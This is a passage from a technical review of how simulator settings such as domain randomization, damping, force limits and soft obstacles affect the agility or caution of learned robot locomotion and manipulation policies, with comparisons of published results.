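| Trot, default | 17 ± 1 | 50 ± 7 | Yes |
| Trot, high gain | 17 ± 4 | 18 ± 6 | No |
| Trot, high gain, randomized | 41 ± 1 | 12 ± 8 | No |

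Randomization tripled the delay that the pacing robot could tolerate, to almost ten times what the hardware needed, but the robot could withstand only weaker pushes, and the extra payload it could carry fell from 18 to 9 kg. Xie and colleagues conclude that the policy had lost useful robustness and gained a kind that the robot would never need.

The evidence for this trade-off is narrower than the evidence for the loss of speed. Xie and colleagues measured it only in simulation, and only in designs that failed on the real robot with or without randomization. For the high-gain trot, the difference in push resistance is within the spread of the results. In both gaits, changing the design reduced push resistance more than adding randomization afterward did.

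The high-gain trot also shows that stiff movement can have causes other than randomization. On the real Laikago, it was very stiff and sensitive to the timing of contacts. If a foot had not yet landed when the policy expected it to be on the ground, the robot sometimes kicked it backward. The joints followed their targets closely with the higher gain, whereas with the lower gain the policy used its targets mainly to control force, as Jueying's did, which tends to work better when a foot lands early or late. The high-gain trot was stiff despite randomization, and removing the randomization wouldn't have fixed it.

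Randomization helped in the case of delay. Policies trained without it failed when the delay exceeded 17 ms. Xie and colleagues trained another policy in which only the delay varied, up to 20 ms, and it tolerated delays of up to 32 ms in simulation and on the real robot. They recommend randomizing a quantity only if tests show that an error in it matters. They don't report this policy's top speed or its resistance to pushes, so randomizing the delay may also have reduced one or both.

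These were slow gaits, and the researchers expected the gap between simulation and hardware to be larger for running and jumping. The unrandomized policies had little need for randomization at around 1 m/s, but we don't know from this whether a galloping robot could do without it.

### Random forces instead of random parameters

Later experiments support the finding that wide ranges can produce caution, but not the idea that randomization is generally unnecessary. *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization* (Campanaro, Gangapurwala et al., 2024) replaces the long list of randomized parameters with random torques added to the PD controller's output at each joint. In half of the simulated robots, the random torque changes at every control step, so a joint reaches its target sooner or later than expected, much as it would with errors in delay, friction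 or inertia. In the other half, the torque stays constant for a whole episode, which has an effect similar to a hidden payload or a misplaced joint. Engineers only have to set two numbers, the maximum size of each kind of torque.

Campanaro and colleagues also published videos of Unitree's A1 quadruped running policies trained with four methods. One policy used the randomization ranges from an existing method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), but not the module that lets an RMA policy adapt to hidden conditions.

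| Training | Behavior of the A1 |
|---|---|
| Random joint torques | Dynamic and robust |
| RMA's ranges, no adaptation module | Conservative |
| Smaller ranges | More dynamic, followed faster commands |
| No randomization | Did not transfer to the real robot |

As the two-gait example predicts, wide hidden variation led to caution, and narrower variation allowed faster movement. The last row differs from the Laikago result, perhaps because the robots and training designs differed. Success without randomization on one quadruped therefore doesn't guarantee success on another.

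The videos come without measured speeds or repeated training runs, and the comparison doesn't include RMA's ranges with the adaptation module restored. It therefore gives more direct support to the claim that narrower ranges reduce caution than to the claim that adaptation does. The Mini Cheetah's sprints are better evidence that an adaptive policy can be fast despite wide ranges.

The quantitative tests of random torques used a simulated ANYmal C, a larger quadruped. The robot had to climb at least one step and advance 2.5 m within 8 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.5 m/s. The combined method often performed nearly as well as a policy trained with extensive randomization and a learned motor model, and sometimes better. At that speed, the tests measured robustness, and a timid policy could have passed them.

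Random disturbances in training can also lead a robot to guard against pushes in ways other than taking short steps or moving slowly. When Campanaro and colleagues pushed ANYmal's body during training with random forces of more than 5 N or torques of more than 3 N·m, the robot began to pronk, springing off all four feet at once. This gait resisted pushes well, but it wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real machine, so they applied disturbances only to the joints.

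### Showing the policy an undisturbed gait

One response to the trade-off is to keep the wide randomization but show the policy what it would do under ideal conditions. *Learning Robotic Policy with Imagined Transition* (Xiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) attributes conservative behavior partly to hidden parameters and partly to the larger range of situations a randomized policy has to explore. In the paper's comparison, robust policies received less reward in training and carried the body lower when deployed.

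The LIT method first trains an ideal policy in a simulator with fixed physics and no disturbances, along with a network that predicts what the robot will sense next in that simulator. It then trains the final policy under randomization, with friction from 0.2 to 1.25, delays of up to 15 ms and external forces of up to 30 N. At each step, the final policy receives the ideal policy's command and the predicted next observation as extra inputs. If the predictor is uncertain, as it tends to be when something disturbs the robot, LIT shrinks the prediction toward zero.

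The table gives the average squared error between the robot's requested and actual speeds over 1,000 simulated trials. The baseline is HIMLoco, a method already designed to infer the robot's surroundings from its movements.

| Terrain | Linear speed: baseline → LIT | Turning rate: baseline → LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth slopes | 0.170 → 0.120 | 0.101 → 0.099 |
| Rough slopes | 0.387 → 0.162 | 0.164 → 0.130 |
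| Stairs | 2.371 → 0.992 | 0.515 → 0.552 |
| Separate obstacles | 1.955 → 0.120 | 0.220 → 0.099 |

The linear errors on slopes and stairs fell by 29% to 58%, while the turning error on stairs rose slightly. The last row needs checking before anyone relies on it, because both LIT values are identical to those for smooth slopes. That could be a copying error, since it would be surprising if a robot crossed obstacles exactly as accurately as a smooth slope.

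Out of 2,000 random pushes, LIT's robots also survived over 300 more than the baseline's did. When a real A1 was asked to walk at 1 m/s, LIT's average error was lower in all five test scenarios, including walking on a lawn, carrying 3 kg and recovering from disturbances. So the method seems to improve both accuracy and robustness. But Xiao and colleagues didn't measure top speed or jumping, and a policy that follows a 1 m/s command more closely isn't necessarily bolder.

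Showing the policy an example of an ideal gait also has limits. In the two-gait case, the bold gait still averages −5 at even odds, so a well-trained policy that can't tell which surface it is on should still choose the timid gait. An example helps if the policy was cautious because training had not found the better gait, or if comparing the imagined movement with the real one reveals something about the surface. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Some of the improvement could come from faster learning, since the main tests compared policies after the same 2,000 training iterations.

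### Learning a correction from the real robot

Engineers can also reduce the uncertainty itself by measuring how the simulator differs from the robot. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, did this with Unitree's G1 humanoid. They first trained policies in simulation to imitate human movements from video, ran them on the real robot, and recorded the commands and resulting motion. Replaying the same commands in simulation produced a different motion, and they trained a second network to correct for the difference:

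s_{t+1} = f_sim(s_t, a_t + Δa_t)

Here, s is the robot's state, a the recorded command, f_sim the simulator and Δa the learned correction. The network earns reward when the corrected simulation ends up where the real robot did. Gao and colleagues then freeze the network, train the original policy further in the corrected simulator, and deploy that policy without the correction.

In their example, a simulator overestimates motor strength, so the simulated robot can jump but the real one cannot. The correction learns to weaken the leg commands, which makes the simulator stricter but more accurate, as the refined motor envelope did for BlackPanther2. In principle, a correction could also strengthen commands where the simulator underestimates the robot's strength. But it would need recordings that show the extra strength, and a policy that never drives the real robot's motors hard would not produce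 them.

On the real G1, ASAP reduced the average position error of the body parts by 18% for a kick (from 61.2 to 50.2 mm) and by 30% for "Silencer", a basketball celebration that involves balancing on one leg (from 159 to 112 mm). The paper's conclusion gives a figure of up to 52.7% for transfer to the real robot, which these position errors don't support.

The hardware tests also don't show that ASAP made an over-cautious robot agile. The paper presents over-cautious policies as a drawback of domain randomization, but the uncorrected policies had themselves trained with basic randomization, and one of them made the real G1 leap forward by more than a meter. ASAP was not compared on hardware with a widely randomized policy. The closest test used a second simulator, Genesis, in place of the real robot. There, further training with the learned correction gave an error of 126 mm, compared with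 150 or 173 mm (the paper gives both figures) for the best level of random command noise. At least between simulators, then, correcting for the actual errors gave more accurate results than adding undirected noise.

Gao and colleagues did observe one kind of caution, which came from the training task. A policy learning to jump often failed early on and learned to stay on the ground, which avoided the penalties for bad landings. To address this, they initially ended an episode only when the robot deviated from the human movement by more than 1.5 m, then gradually tightened the limit to 0.3 m.

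The method needs a motion-capture system, and correcting all 23 joints would have required over 400 recorded movements. Two G1 robots broke during data collection, so the researchers settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the four ankle joints. Miller and colleagues' fit for Spot used much less data, but it could adjust only the parameters they had chosen in advance.

### Variation the robot will really meet

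A robot's mass, motor limits and computing delay usually change little from day to day, so a team can measure them and train with a narrow range around the measured values. Floors and payloads vary more, and a team can't determine in the laboratory what surface a delivery robot will walk on next week.

Taylor, Bashkirov and colleagues (2021) used wide ranges for this reason in *Learning Bipedal Robot Locomotion from Human Movement*. They trained a 30 cm humanoid at Sony with friction from 0.05 to 0.5 and ground stiffness that varied by a factor of 100. They contrast this with an earlier method that avoided randomization but had only demonstrated walking on one type of surface. They also varied the play in the joints from 0 to 5°, gradually increasing the maximum during training. The policy learned to overshoot its target angles to make up for the play, so this hidden defect led to larger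 commands. The friction range may still be pessimistic for many homes, since even its upper end is below the 0.6 that *The Open Ant* measured on its floor.

Unknown loads are another good reason for variation. Campanaro and colleagues applied constant random torques in half of their training runs and obtained policies that stayed robust under an unmodeled payload of up to 42% of the robot's weight. A robot that carries whatever people put on it needs that ability, even if it walks somewhat more slowly when empty.

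Adaptive policies in particular need varied training. A network can't learn to distinguish ice from grass if every training floor is grass. Xie and colleagues accept this for policies that use memory to cross difficult terrain, but point out that this randomization varies the environment, not the robot's own parameters. Removing the environment randomization would make the robot less cautious in training but leave it unable to recognize when caution is necessary.

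How often each condition appears in training matters, as well as how wide the range is. Suppose 5% of the floors a robot will meet are slippery, but half of its training floors are. If it can't sense which floors are slippery, it learns the timid gait and earns 4 points per floor. If it trained at the real odds, it would learn the bold gait and earn 8.5, but it would fall on one floor in twenty. Whether its owner should accept those falls depends on how well the 20-point penalty reflects the harm a fall does. That penalty may be far too large for a 1.5 kg humanoid on a carpet and far too small for an 80 kg one near people.

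## Stiff, slow or hesitant manipulation

A robot arm or hand can be stiff in two senses. Mechanical stiffness comes from the controller. With a high stiffness gain, the arm stays close to its target and pushes back hard when displaced, so unexpected contacts produce large forces. Behavioral stiffness means that the robot's movements are few, slow and repetitive. The two can occur together, as they did in Laikago's high-gain trot, but neither implies the other.

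In *Tune to Learn*, Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) deliberately trained simulated arms to behave differently from what their controllers' stiffness would suggest. They gave one arm a soft, low-gain controller, pushed it at random during training, and rewarded it for staying very close to a target pose. It learned to resist pushes as a stiff arm would. Another arm learned to yield, although its controller was stiff, after training with a more forgiving reward and a penalty for changing commands. This is possible because the policy observes the arm's position and can keep moving the controller's target.

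They also trained policies for seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer and turning a cube in a hand. Every task had a policy with at least 99% success at each of four extreme combinations of stiffness and damping. But they had retuned the step size, which is how far a command could move the target, for each combination. A team that changes a gain without retuning the step size might still lose the skill.

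Stiff and heavily damped controllers transferred worst to a real Franka research arm making reaching movements. The arm mainly failed by oscillating rapidly, which is not over-cautious behavior.

### A peg 2 mm out of line

Suppose an arm lowers a peg into a hole, but its target is 2 mm to one side. A beveled rim guides the peg in, and the wall then keeps it 2 mm from its target. The controller acts like a spring, so the sideways force is

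F = k x

The peg presses on the wall with 2 N at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m and 10 N at 5,000 N/m. If the friction coefficient is 0.5, friction with the wall resists the downward push with 1 N in the soft case and 5 N in the stiff case.

With a force limit of 7.5 N, the soft controller can finish the insertion while staying below the limit, but the stiff controller exceeds it as the peg enters the hole. If exceeding the limit ends the training episode, a policy using the stiff controller can't learn the rest of the insertion.

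A policy that senses force could make the stiff controller work by moving the target toward the center of the hole, since an error of 0.4 mm produces only 2 N. But it has to react before the force gets too high. At 15 commands per second, a stiff arm that meets a hard surface can advance its target by at most 1.5 mm between commands without exceeding the force limit. Its safe speed is therefore 22.5 mm/s, so the limit can make a mechanically stiff arm move slowly and stiffly.

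| | 1,000 N/m | 5,000 N/m |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways force at 2 mm | 2 N | 10 N |
| Largest error within a 7.5 N limit | 7.5 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Safe speed toward an unexpected surface | 112.5 mm/s | 22.5 mm/s |
| Distance the target must lead to push with 15 N | 15 mm | 3 mm |

The last row shows a drawback of soft control. If the engineer also keeps the target within 10 mm of the hand, the soft controller cannot push with more than 10 N, so a part that needs 15 N to snap into place will not go in.

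Sending commands less often can also slow contact. Bronars and colleagues found that lowering the command rate from 100 to 10 per second reduced the share of runs with jitter from 21.8% to 5.0%. But in the peg example, going from 15 to 10 commands per second would cut the stiff arm's safe speed to 15 mm/s.

### Small steps, damping, friction and force penalties

Limiting how far each command can move a joint's target position also limits how fast the joint can be told to move. In *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026), the robot hand receives 15 commands a second, each of which can change a finger joint's target by at most 0.12 radians. The joints therefore can't be commanded to turn faster than 1.8 radians per second, so bending one by 90° takes at least 0.87 seconds.

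Small steps may also limit force, depending on whether the controller adds them to the previous target or to the measured position. The hand in *GenPO++* (2026), which turns a nut, adds each step to the previous target. If the nut resists, the target can keep moving ahead of the finger, and the force builds up. If a controller adds each step to the measured position instead, a 2 mm step at a stiffness of 1,000 N/m never produces more than 2 N, which is too little to open a drawer that needs 5 N.

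Damping also slows an arm. In steady free motion, its speed is

v = (k_p / k_d) × (distance from hand to target)

With stiffness k_p = 1,000 N/m and damping k_d = 200 N·s/m, a target kept 10 mm ahead of the hand moves it at 50 mm/s. Doubling the damping halves the speed, unless the policy can place the target further ahead. An action filter would add more lag.

People can compensate for damping if the interface lets them. Bronars and colleagues had 12 volunteers push a box with a remotely controlled arm in 1,297 trials, after adjusting how strongly the arm responded to their hand movements. With soft, heavily damped gains, the volunteers did about as well as with stiffer ones and finished sooner. This suggests that damping is more likely to make a robot slow when it is combined with a tight step limit.

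Low friction has a different effect on a hand than on a walking robot, because the hand can compensate by squeezing harder. To hold an object of mass m between two fingers, each finger must press with at least

N = mg / (2μ)

To hold a half-kilogram object, two opposing fingers must each press with at least 3.1 N at a friction coefficient of μ = 0.8, and 8.2 N at μ = 0.3. A policy that trained at the lower value and can't sense slip is likely to grip everything hard, including fragile objects. But hand simulations don't always use low friction. *GenPO++* varied the coefficient from 0.5 to 8.0, and most of that range is far above the values for ordinary materials.

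Touch sensing can reduce the need for a hard grip. *HydroShear* (Dang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) simulates how a soft fingertip deforms as an object drags across it or slips. Policies trained with this signal succeeded in 93% of real trials on average across four tasks, including pulling a drawer with a carefully controlled grip. Policies trained with other simulations of the same signal succeeded in 58% to 61%. The study compared touch simulators, so it doesn't show how assuming low friction changes grip force.

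A penalty on contact force can make hovering the best choice. In *Variable Compliance Control for Robotic Peg-in-Hole Assembly* (2020), completing an insertion earns 100 points plus up to 100 for speed, while exceeding the force limit loses 50 points and ends the episode. Leaving aside a separate reward for keeping force near a desired value, hovering earns nothing, so an attempt that would finish in half the allotted time is worth making only if it succeeds more than a quarter of the time. Early in training, when perhaps one attempt in ten succeeds, trying loses 30 points on average.

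In *Constraint-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Variable Impedance Control in Contact-Rich Robotic Insertion*, He and Deng (2026) subtract a small amount from the reward at every step until the peg is fully inserted, partly to discourage hovering. This penalty is a design precaution and doesn't show that their robot would otherwise have hovered.

A robot may also avoid contact because it hasn't learned that contact is useful. *Learning Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation Skills via Privileged Action* (2025) first let a simulated robot pass through the table, then made the table solid again. The robot often kept trying to push through it, so the researchers added a virtual force that let the robot move an object when its hand was close to the object and moving at a similar speed. During training, they gradually replaced this force with actual pushing.

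### What trials on real arms measured

Researchers have measured how force limits and force penalties affect real arms, and there is some evidence about the effects of randomization. No published experiment appears to isolate small steps, strong damping or low assumed friction as the cause of timid behavior in a trained arm or hand. The claim that these settings cause it is based on mechanics and on results from legged robots.

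The most useful measurements come from Noseworthy, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *FORGE*. They trained assembly policies in simulation and ran them on a real Franka arm, with errors of up to 5 mm in the estimated position of the part. Their penalty is

r_force = −β max(0, |F| − F_limit)

The robot incurs no penalty for contact below the limit, so it can search for a hole by touch. The policy receives the limit as an input, which lets an engineer adjust the limit without retraining the policy. Each row of the table covers 45 trials. The reported times include only successful trials, so a robot that hesitated until time ran out would lower the success rate without raising the reported time.

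| Task and training | Success (%) | Time (s) | Peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg, full method | 84 | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Peg, no force penalty | 71 | 2.9 | 16.6 |
| Peg, no randomization | 91 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gear, full method | 98 | 3.1 | 15.1 |
| Gear, no force penalty | 73 | 3.1 | 15.7 |
| Gear, no randomization | 87 | 3.4 | 13.9 |
| Nut, full method | 69 | 11.4 | 14.5 |
| Nut, no randomization | 56 | 11.1 | 14.1 |

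In experiments by Noseworthy and colleagues, the force penalty didn't make the robot hesitant. Removing it lowered the success rate by 13 percentage points for the peg and 25 for the gear, and hardly changed the time taken. The researchers left the nut out of this comparison because it always slipped from the gripper.

Removing randomization of the robot, controller and parts made peg insertion 28% faster, a difference that chance would not easily explain. The gear and nut tasks showed no clear change in speed, and their success rates fell. Randomization may therefore have slowed one of the three tasks, but in further peg trials, policies trained with randomization and force sensing worked more consistently when the researchers changed the controller's gains.

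A test with a snap-fit buckle is the clearest case of a force limit holding back a real arm. The buckle needed 15 N, but the researchers set the limit to 7.5 N and raised it by 5 N after each attempt that the policy judged a failure. All ten runs succeeded, nine of them on the third attempt, when the limit was 17.5 N. The policy already had the skill, but the low limit kept the robot from using it. A high limit also has risks. When the researchers used one from the start and varied the arm's initial position more widely, only six of ten attempts succeeded. They attribute the failures to the part slipping in an unstable grasp.

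He and Deng also give their policy the force limit, between 6.5 and 9 N, and let it choose the gain within a permitted range. In simulation, the policy inserted a peg without exceeding the limit in 85.8% of trials, compared with 50.1% for a fixed gain. Fixed gains had always completed the insertion in earlier calibration trials, so many of the baseline's failures probably came from excessive force rather than excessive caution. The policy advanced more slowly under tighter limits, but its reward explicitly encouraged this. The target could advance at no more than 22.5 mm/s.

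Better force sensing can make a robot gentler and more successful. *InsertAnything* (Ma, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies with penalties on large and abrupt commands, and the real robot still inserted parts with a clearance of 0.02 mm. Adding fingertip force feedback raised the success rate and lowered peak force when the estimated hole position was wrong.

A slow arm may be pushing too hard. In *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter Using Multimodal Force Sensing* (2025), robots learned from human demonstrations to pull objects out of clutter. The vision-only policy timed out most often, but it spent much of that time pressing hard without moving. It failed to react to large forces 412 times, compared with 22 for the policy with force information. A hand can also stall because an object gets stuck in it. In *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a cube became wedged between the fingers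 and palm of a real robot hand. Loosening a simulator's force limits would not fix either problem.

### PIN-WM and the width of randomization

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) also warns that wide randomization can make a policy conservative, and recommends measuring the important dynamics first. In *PIN-WM*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to pushing a T-shaped block into place and flipping a mug without grasping it.

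In work by Li, Zhao and colleagues, a robot first pushes an object in a straight line while a camera records it. An algorithm adjusts the simulated mass, inertia, friction and bounce until the rendered video resembles the recording. Training then varies these values within 10% of the estimates. The researchers argue that much wider ranges make learning harder and often produce conservative policies, though they cite earlier work for the claim about conservatism.

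They tested the effect of width in simulation, shrinking a wide range around the true values:

| Physics used in training | Push success (%) | Flip success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 98 | 89 |
| Estimated values, varied by 10% | 97 | 83 |
| Quarter of the wide range | 78 | 61 |
| Half of the wide range | 56 | 43 |
| Full wide range | 33 | 32 |

This is strong evidence that wide randomization hurt these tasks, even though the widely randomized policies received a history of recent observations and commands from which they could have inferred the physics. On the real robot, with 20 trials per task, PIN-WM succeeded in 75% of pushes and 65% of flips, compared with 10% and 25% for wide randomization. Without the 10% variation, it succeeded in 65% and 60%, only two fewer pushes and one fewer flip. Most of the improvement therefore came from estimating the physics.

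The success rates in this comparison don't show whether a policy was too cautious, since it can fail by pushing too gently, too hard or in the wrong place. Li, Zhao and colleagues also report the average number of steps, which was 37.5 for PIN-WM's real pushes and 87.5 for wide randomization. These averages seem to include failed runs, since a policy that never succeeded has an average of exactly 100, the maximum. But if every failed push counted as 100 steps, the 90% that failed under wide randomization would by themselves bring its average to 90, more than the reported 87.5. The averages therefore can't show whether the successful pushes under wide randomization were slow.

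The only failure that the paper describes in terms of force involved too much force rather than too little. On slippery glass, policies trained with ASID, a competing estimation method, repeatedly pushed the object too hard just before it reached the target. They succeeded in 5% of trials with the T-shaped block and none with a cube, compared with 45% and 40% for PIN-WM. Overestimated friction could explain the excess force, since ASID had estimated a friction coefficient of 0.0445 in the simulated pushing task, where the true value was 0.03.

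## What agile-locomotion and parkour work relaxed

Some robots trained in simulation can now climb boxes taller than they are and leap gaps longer than their bodies. Some of the teams that trained them loosened conservative simulator settings, mostly for only part of training, while others made their simulators stricter. If conservative settings were the main cause of timid behavior, all of these teams should have needed to loosen them.

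If engineers restore a strict setting before training ends, the policy can no longer use behavior that depended on the loose one. Some of the changes described earlier were meant to be permanent. Spot's fitted motor limits replaced the original guesses because they matched the robot better, and the fast-motion teacher in *Athena-WBC* never had effort and smoothness penalties.

### Obstacles that a robot can pass through

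The best-measured temporary relaxation comes from Zhuang, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Parkour Learning*. They worked with two small quadrupeds, Unitree's A1 and Go1, and trained a separate policy for each of five skills: climbing, leaping, crawling under a barrier, tilting to squeeze through a slit, and running. Every policy earned the same kind of reward at each step:

r = 2 − α₁|v_x − v_target| − α₂v_y² + α₃e^(−|ω|) − α₄ Σ|τq̇|²

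The constant 2 rewards the robot for staying alive. The other terms favor moving forward at a target speed of around 1 m/s, not drifting sideways, not turning, and using little motor power (torque τ times joint speed q̇).

With the reward weights used for climbing, a robot that stands still in front of a box earns about 1.1 points per step, while one moving at the target speed earns about 2.1 minus an energy penalty. Because standing still earns about half the reward and early attempts to climb a solid box mostly fail, training can easily produce a policy that waits at the box.

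Zhuang and colleagues dealt with this by using a soft dynamics constraint, which let the robot pass through obstacles but penalized it for doing so. They took the idea from direct collocation, a motion-planning method that can tolerate violations of physics while it searches for a solution. They note that earlier work on robot manipulation had explored something similar.

To measure a violation, they placed sample points throughout the robot's body and counted those inside an obstacle. The penalty is

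r_penetrate = −Σ_p (α₅·1[p] + α₆·d(p))·v_x

where 1[p] is 1 if point p is inside the obstacle and 0 otherwise, and d(p) is its depth below the surface. The hips and shoulders contain the motors, so they received more points, which makes it costlier to drag those parts through a box.

Because the penalty is multiplied by v_x, the robot can't reduce the total by sprinting. Suppose 20 points on the robot are inside a box at an average depth of 10 cm. With the climbing weights of 0.01, the penalty is 0.22 per step at 1 m/s and 0.44 at 2 m/s. The boxes are 0.8 m long and the policy acts 50 times a second, so the crossing takes 40 steps at 1 m/s and 20 at 2 m/s. The total penalty is 8.8 at either speed.

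In this example, wading through the box at 1 m/s earns almost 1.9 points per step, compared with 1.1 for waiting in front of it, so waiting is no longer the best choice. The robot can earn a little more each time it lifts a leg or its body further out of the box. It can therefore learn to climb gradually instead of having to find a complete climb by chance.

An automatic curriculum sets the size of the obstacles. Each simulated robot has a difficulty score s, which starts at 0 and can rise to 1. If its average penetration reward over an episode is above a threshold, s rises by 0.05, and if not, s falls by the same amount. The next obstacle then has the size

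(1 − s)·l_easy + s·l_hard

For climbing, the box height increases from 20 cm (easy) to 45 cm (hard) in steps of 1.25 cm. Gaps grow from 20 to 80 cm in steps of 3 cm.

Once a policy had nearly stopped improving, Zhuang and colleagues made the obstacles solid, dropped the penetration penalty and continued training with obstacles of random size. Training with penetrable obstacles took 12 hours on one graphics processor, and training with solid ones took 6. They skipped the first stage for running, which involves no obstacles.

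They also trained policies with solid obstacles from the start. The table gives success rates in simulation, averaged over 100 trials and three training runs. Some test obstacles were harder than any in training, with boxes up to 50 cm high and gaps up to 90 cm long.

| Skill | Soft obstacles, then solid (%) | Solid throughout (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Climb | 95 | 0 |
| Leap | 82 | 0 |
| Crawl | 100 | 93 |
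| Tilt | 100 | 86 |

Without the soft stage, the robot failed completely at the two hardest skills, which it could otherwise perform. The stage mattered much less for the other skills. A method that rewards the robot for reaching unfamiliar situations also made no progress on climbing or leaping.

These results suggest that robots trained with solid obstacles from the start failed because they never discovered climbing and leaping. The final policies do both in a simulator with solid obstacles, so both skills were physically possible. The policies also kept climbing and leaping after the penetration penalty was removed, so these skills must have earned more reward than waiting did. A soft stage therefore wouldn't help a robot whose simulated motors are too weak to jump. It could cross the gap while the physics was soft, but would fail again once the physics became strict.

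The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the soft obstacles. The automatic curriculum relies on the penetration penalty, so training with solid obstacles throughout presumably didn't use the curriculum. Some of the improvement may come from starting with smaller boxes and gaps.

Zhuang and colleagues also made a lasting change by setting the energy weight α₄ for climbing and leaping to 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the weight for crawling. A joint that delivers 25 N·m at 10 radians per second produces 250 watts, which incurs a penalty of 0.125 points per step at the lower weight and 1.25 at the higher one. At the crawling weight, four such joints would incur a penalty of 5 points per step, far more than the maximum reward for moving forward. The lower weight may therefore have been necessary for explosive movements. But the policies trained only with solid obstacles apparently had the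 same low weight and still learned neither climbing nor leaping, so it was not sufficient.

### What the real A1 could do

The real robot can't measure obstacles exactly, so Zhuang and colleagues trained another policy to imitate all five specialists using images from the robot's depth camera. The obstacles were solid during this stage too. In simulation, the combined policy climbed in 86% of trials and leaped in 80%. A version taught by the same specialists but without camera images succeeded at neither. The soft stage therefore doesn't fully explain the final robot's agility, which also depends on seeing the obstacle in time.

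The real A1 climbed a 40 cm box, about one and a half times its own height, and crossed a 60 cm gap, succeeding in eight of ten trials on each. When a first attempt at a high obstacle failed, the robot would push itself away to make room for another run-up, although nobody had programmed this behavior.

Zhuang and colleagues capped the A1's motors at a conservative 25 N·m on the robot to avoid damage, about a quarter below the 33.5 N·m the motors can briefly deliver. They enforced the cap by restricting the target angles. The robot could still climb and leap at these sizes. It might have cleared larger obstacles at full torque, but they report no such test.

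### Strict limits that leave effort free

*SoloParkour* (Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues, 2024) approached similar skills but kept obstacles solid and set explicit limits on torque and on joint position, speed and acceleration. The robot, Solo-12, is a light quadruped with 3D-printed plastic shells. It is about the size of a Go1 but has a third to a half of the Go1's thrust-to-weight ratio.

They wrote each limit as a constraint. For torque, the amount of violation is

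c = |τ| − τ_lim

and only positive values count. An effort penalty works differently, because it charges for every newton-meter. Say the limit is 25 N·m, walking takes 5 N·m and a jump takes 20 N·m. A penalty on squared torque charges 16 times as much per step for the jump as for walking, even though the motor can easily manage both. The constraint charges nothing for either. It only discourages the policy from exceeding 25 N·m, in the same way that the force penalty in *FORGE* allowed contact up to a threshold.

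To enforce the constraints, the researchers used a method called Constraints as Terminations, which maximizes

E Σ_t [Π_{t′≤t} γ(1 − δ_t′)] r_t

Here γ is a discount that makes later rewards count slightly less, and δ is a probability of ending the episode:

δ = max_i p_i · clip(c_i⁺ / c_i^max, 0, 1)

Here c_i⁺ is the positive part of the violation of constraint i, c_i^max is a running average of the worst recent violations, and p_i is the highest termination probability for that constraint. A violation reduces the current reward and all later rewards by the fraction δ.

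Suppose a push-off lasts an eighth of a second, or about six time steps, and exceeds the torque limit throughout. The robot loses about 6% of its later reward if δ is 0.01 and about 26% if δ is 0.05. It loses no reward if the push-off stays just below the limit.

The same excess also counts more as the policy improves, because the method scales it against the worst recent violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues take the square root of each violation first, so if the worst recent excess was 20 N·m, an excess of 5 N·m counts half as much. Once the worst has fallen to 5 N·m, an excess of 5 N·m counts in full.

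SoloParkour relaxed its limits at first, then tightened them by gradually raising p_i for the torque, speed, acceleration and position constraints, so that the policy could discover agile movements early and learn to respect the limits later. SoloParkour also found that agile skills were easier to discover with low damping but transferred better with high damping, so it increased the damping gain from 0.05 to 0.2 during the first training stage.

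The change in damping is large for such a weak robot. With Solo-12's stiffness gain of 4, a joint whose target is half a radian ahead gets 2 N·m of torque at rest. If the joint is turning toward the target at 10 radians per second, a damping gain of 0.05 leaves 1.5 N·m, while a gain of 0.2 leaves none. To get 1.5 N·m at the higher gain, the policy must set the target 0.875 radians ahead. A policy that has already learned to jump can adjust to this gradually. The size of the benefit is unknown because the paper reports no success rates for training at a constant damping gain.

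On the real Solo-12, the policies climbed a 40 cm step in 85% of trials, leaped a 35 cm gap in 70% and crawled under a 20 cm barrier in every trial. Each figure covers 20 trials, ten for each of two training runs. The gap was 78% of the robot's length, a shorter leap than the A1's, but Solo-12's weaker motors are enough to explain the difference.

Chane-Sane and colleagues enforced two rules fully from the start, including a ban on knee and body collisions. The Solo-12 robot still climbed a step one and a half times its height, evidently without resting a knee on the edge.

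Finding a torque limit in a simulator is weak evidence that the limit is making a robot over-cautious. If the simulator also penalizes effort well below the limit, that penalty is a more likely cause.

Constraints can still reduce performance. When Chane-Sane and colleagues removed them from the second training stage, the policy completed more of the terrain in simulation but violated the limits much more often. With constraints, the robot exceeded the torque limit in under 4% of steps on most levels. The researchers considered the unconstrained policy unsuitable for the robot and reported no hardware trial of it, so the extra progress could include real ability as well as exploits. They also described constraints as crucial for transfer and easier to tune than penalties, but they did not compare them with a policy trained with penalties.

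Solo-12's simulator was also too permissive in one respect. The policy respected the motor limits but probably drew more current than the battery could supply, which may have damaged the batteries during the experiments. Spot's simulator was too permissive in a similar way.

The task reward was more permissive than the usual one for tracking a requested speed. Chane-Sane and colleagues adapted it from an earlier system, *Extreme Parkour* (2023). It increases with speed in the requested direction and stays constant above the requested speed:

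r = min(v_forward, v_requested)

If the operator requests 1 m/s and the robot accelerates to 2 m/s for a run-up, it keeps the full reward, whereas the exponential tracking reward from the earlier standing-still example would fall by 98%. Not penalizing the extra speed may avoid part of the problem that Frey and colleagues noted with speed tracking and gaps, though a robot that slows down to prepare for a jump would still lose reward.

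### Adding difficulty after the skill

Simulator training can also start with easy conditions that are realistic for some places, such as a flat floor, and add harder ones later. *HuMBLE* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) used this order to train humanoids to walk and run in a human style. The researchers first trained a teacher policy to imitate recorded human movement, then used it to train a student policy that follows a requested speed and turning rate.

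When Zhang and colleagues first ran the final policy on a real Unitree G1, the robot's ankles were too stiff. This had caused no problems in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. They responded by adding uneven ground to the training, with random height changes of up to 2.5 cm in either direction. They treated the stiffness as a result of too little variation in training, although wide randomization is often blamed for stiffness.

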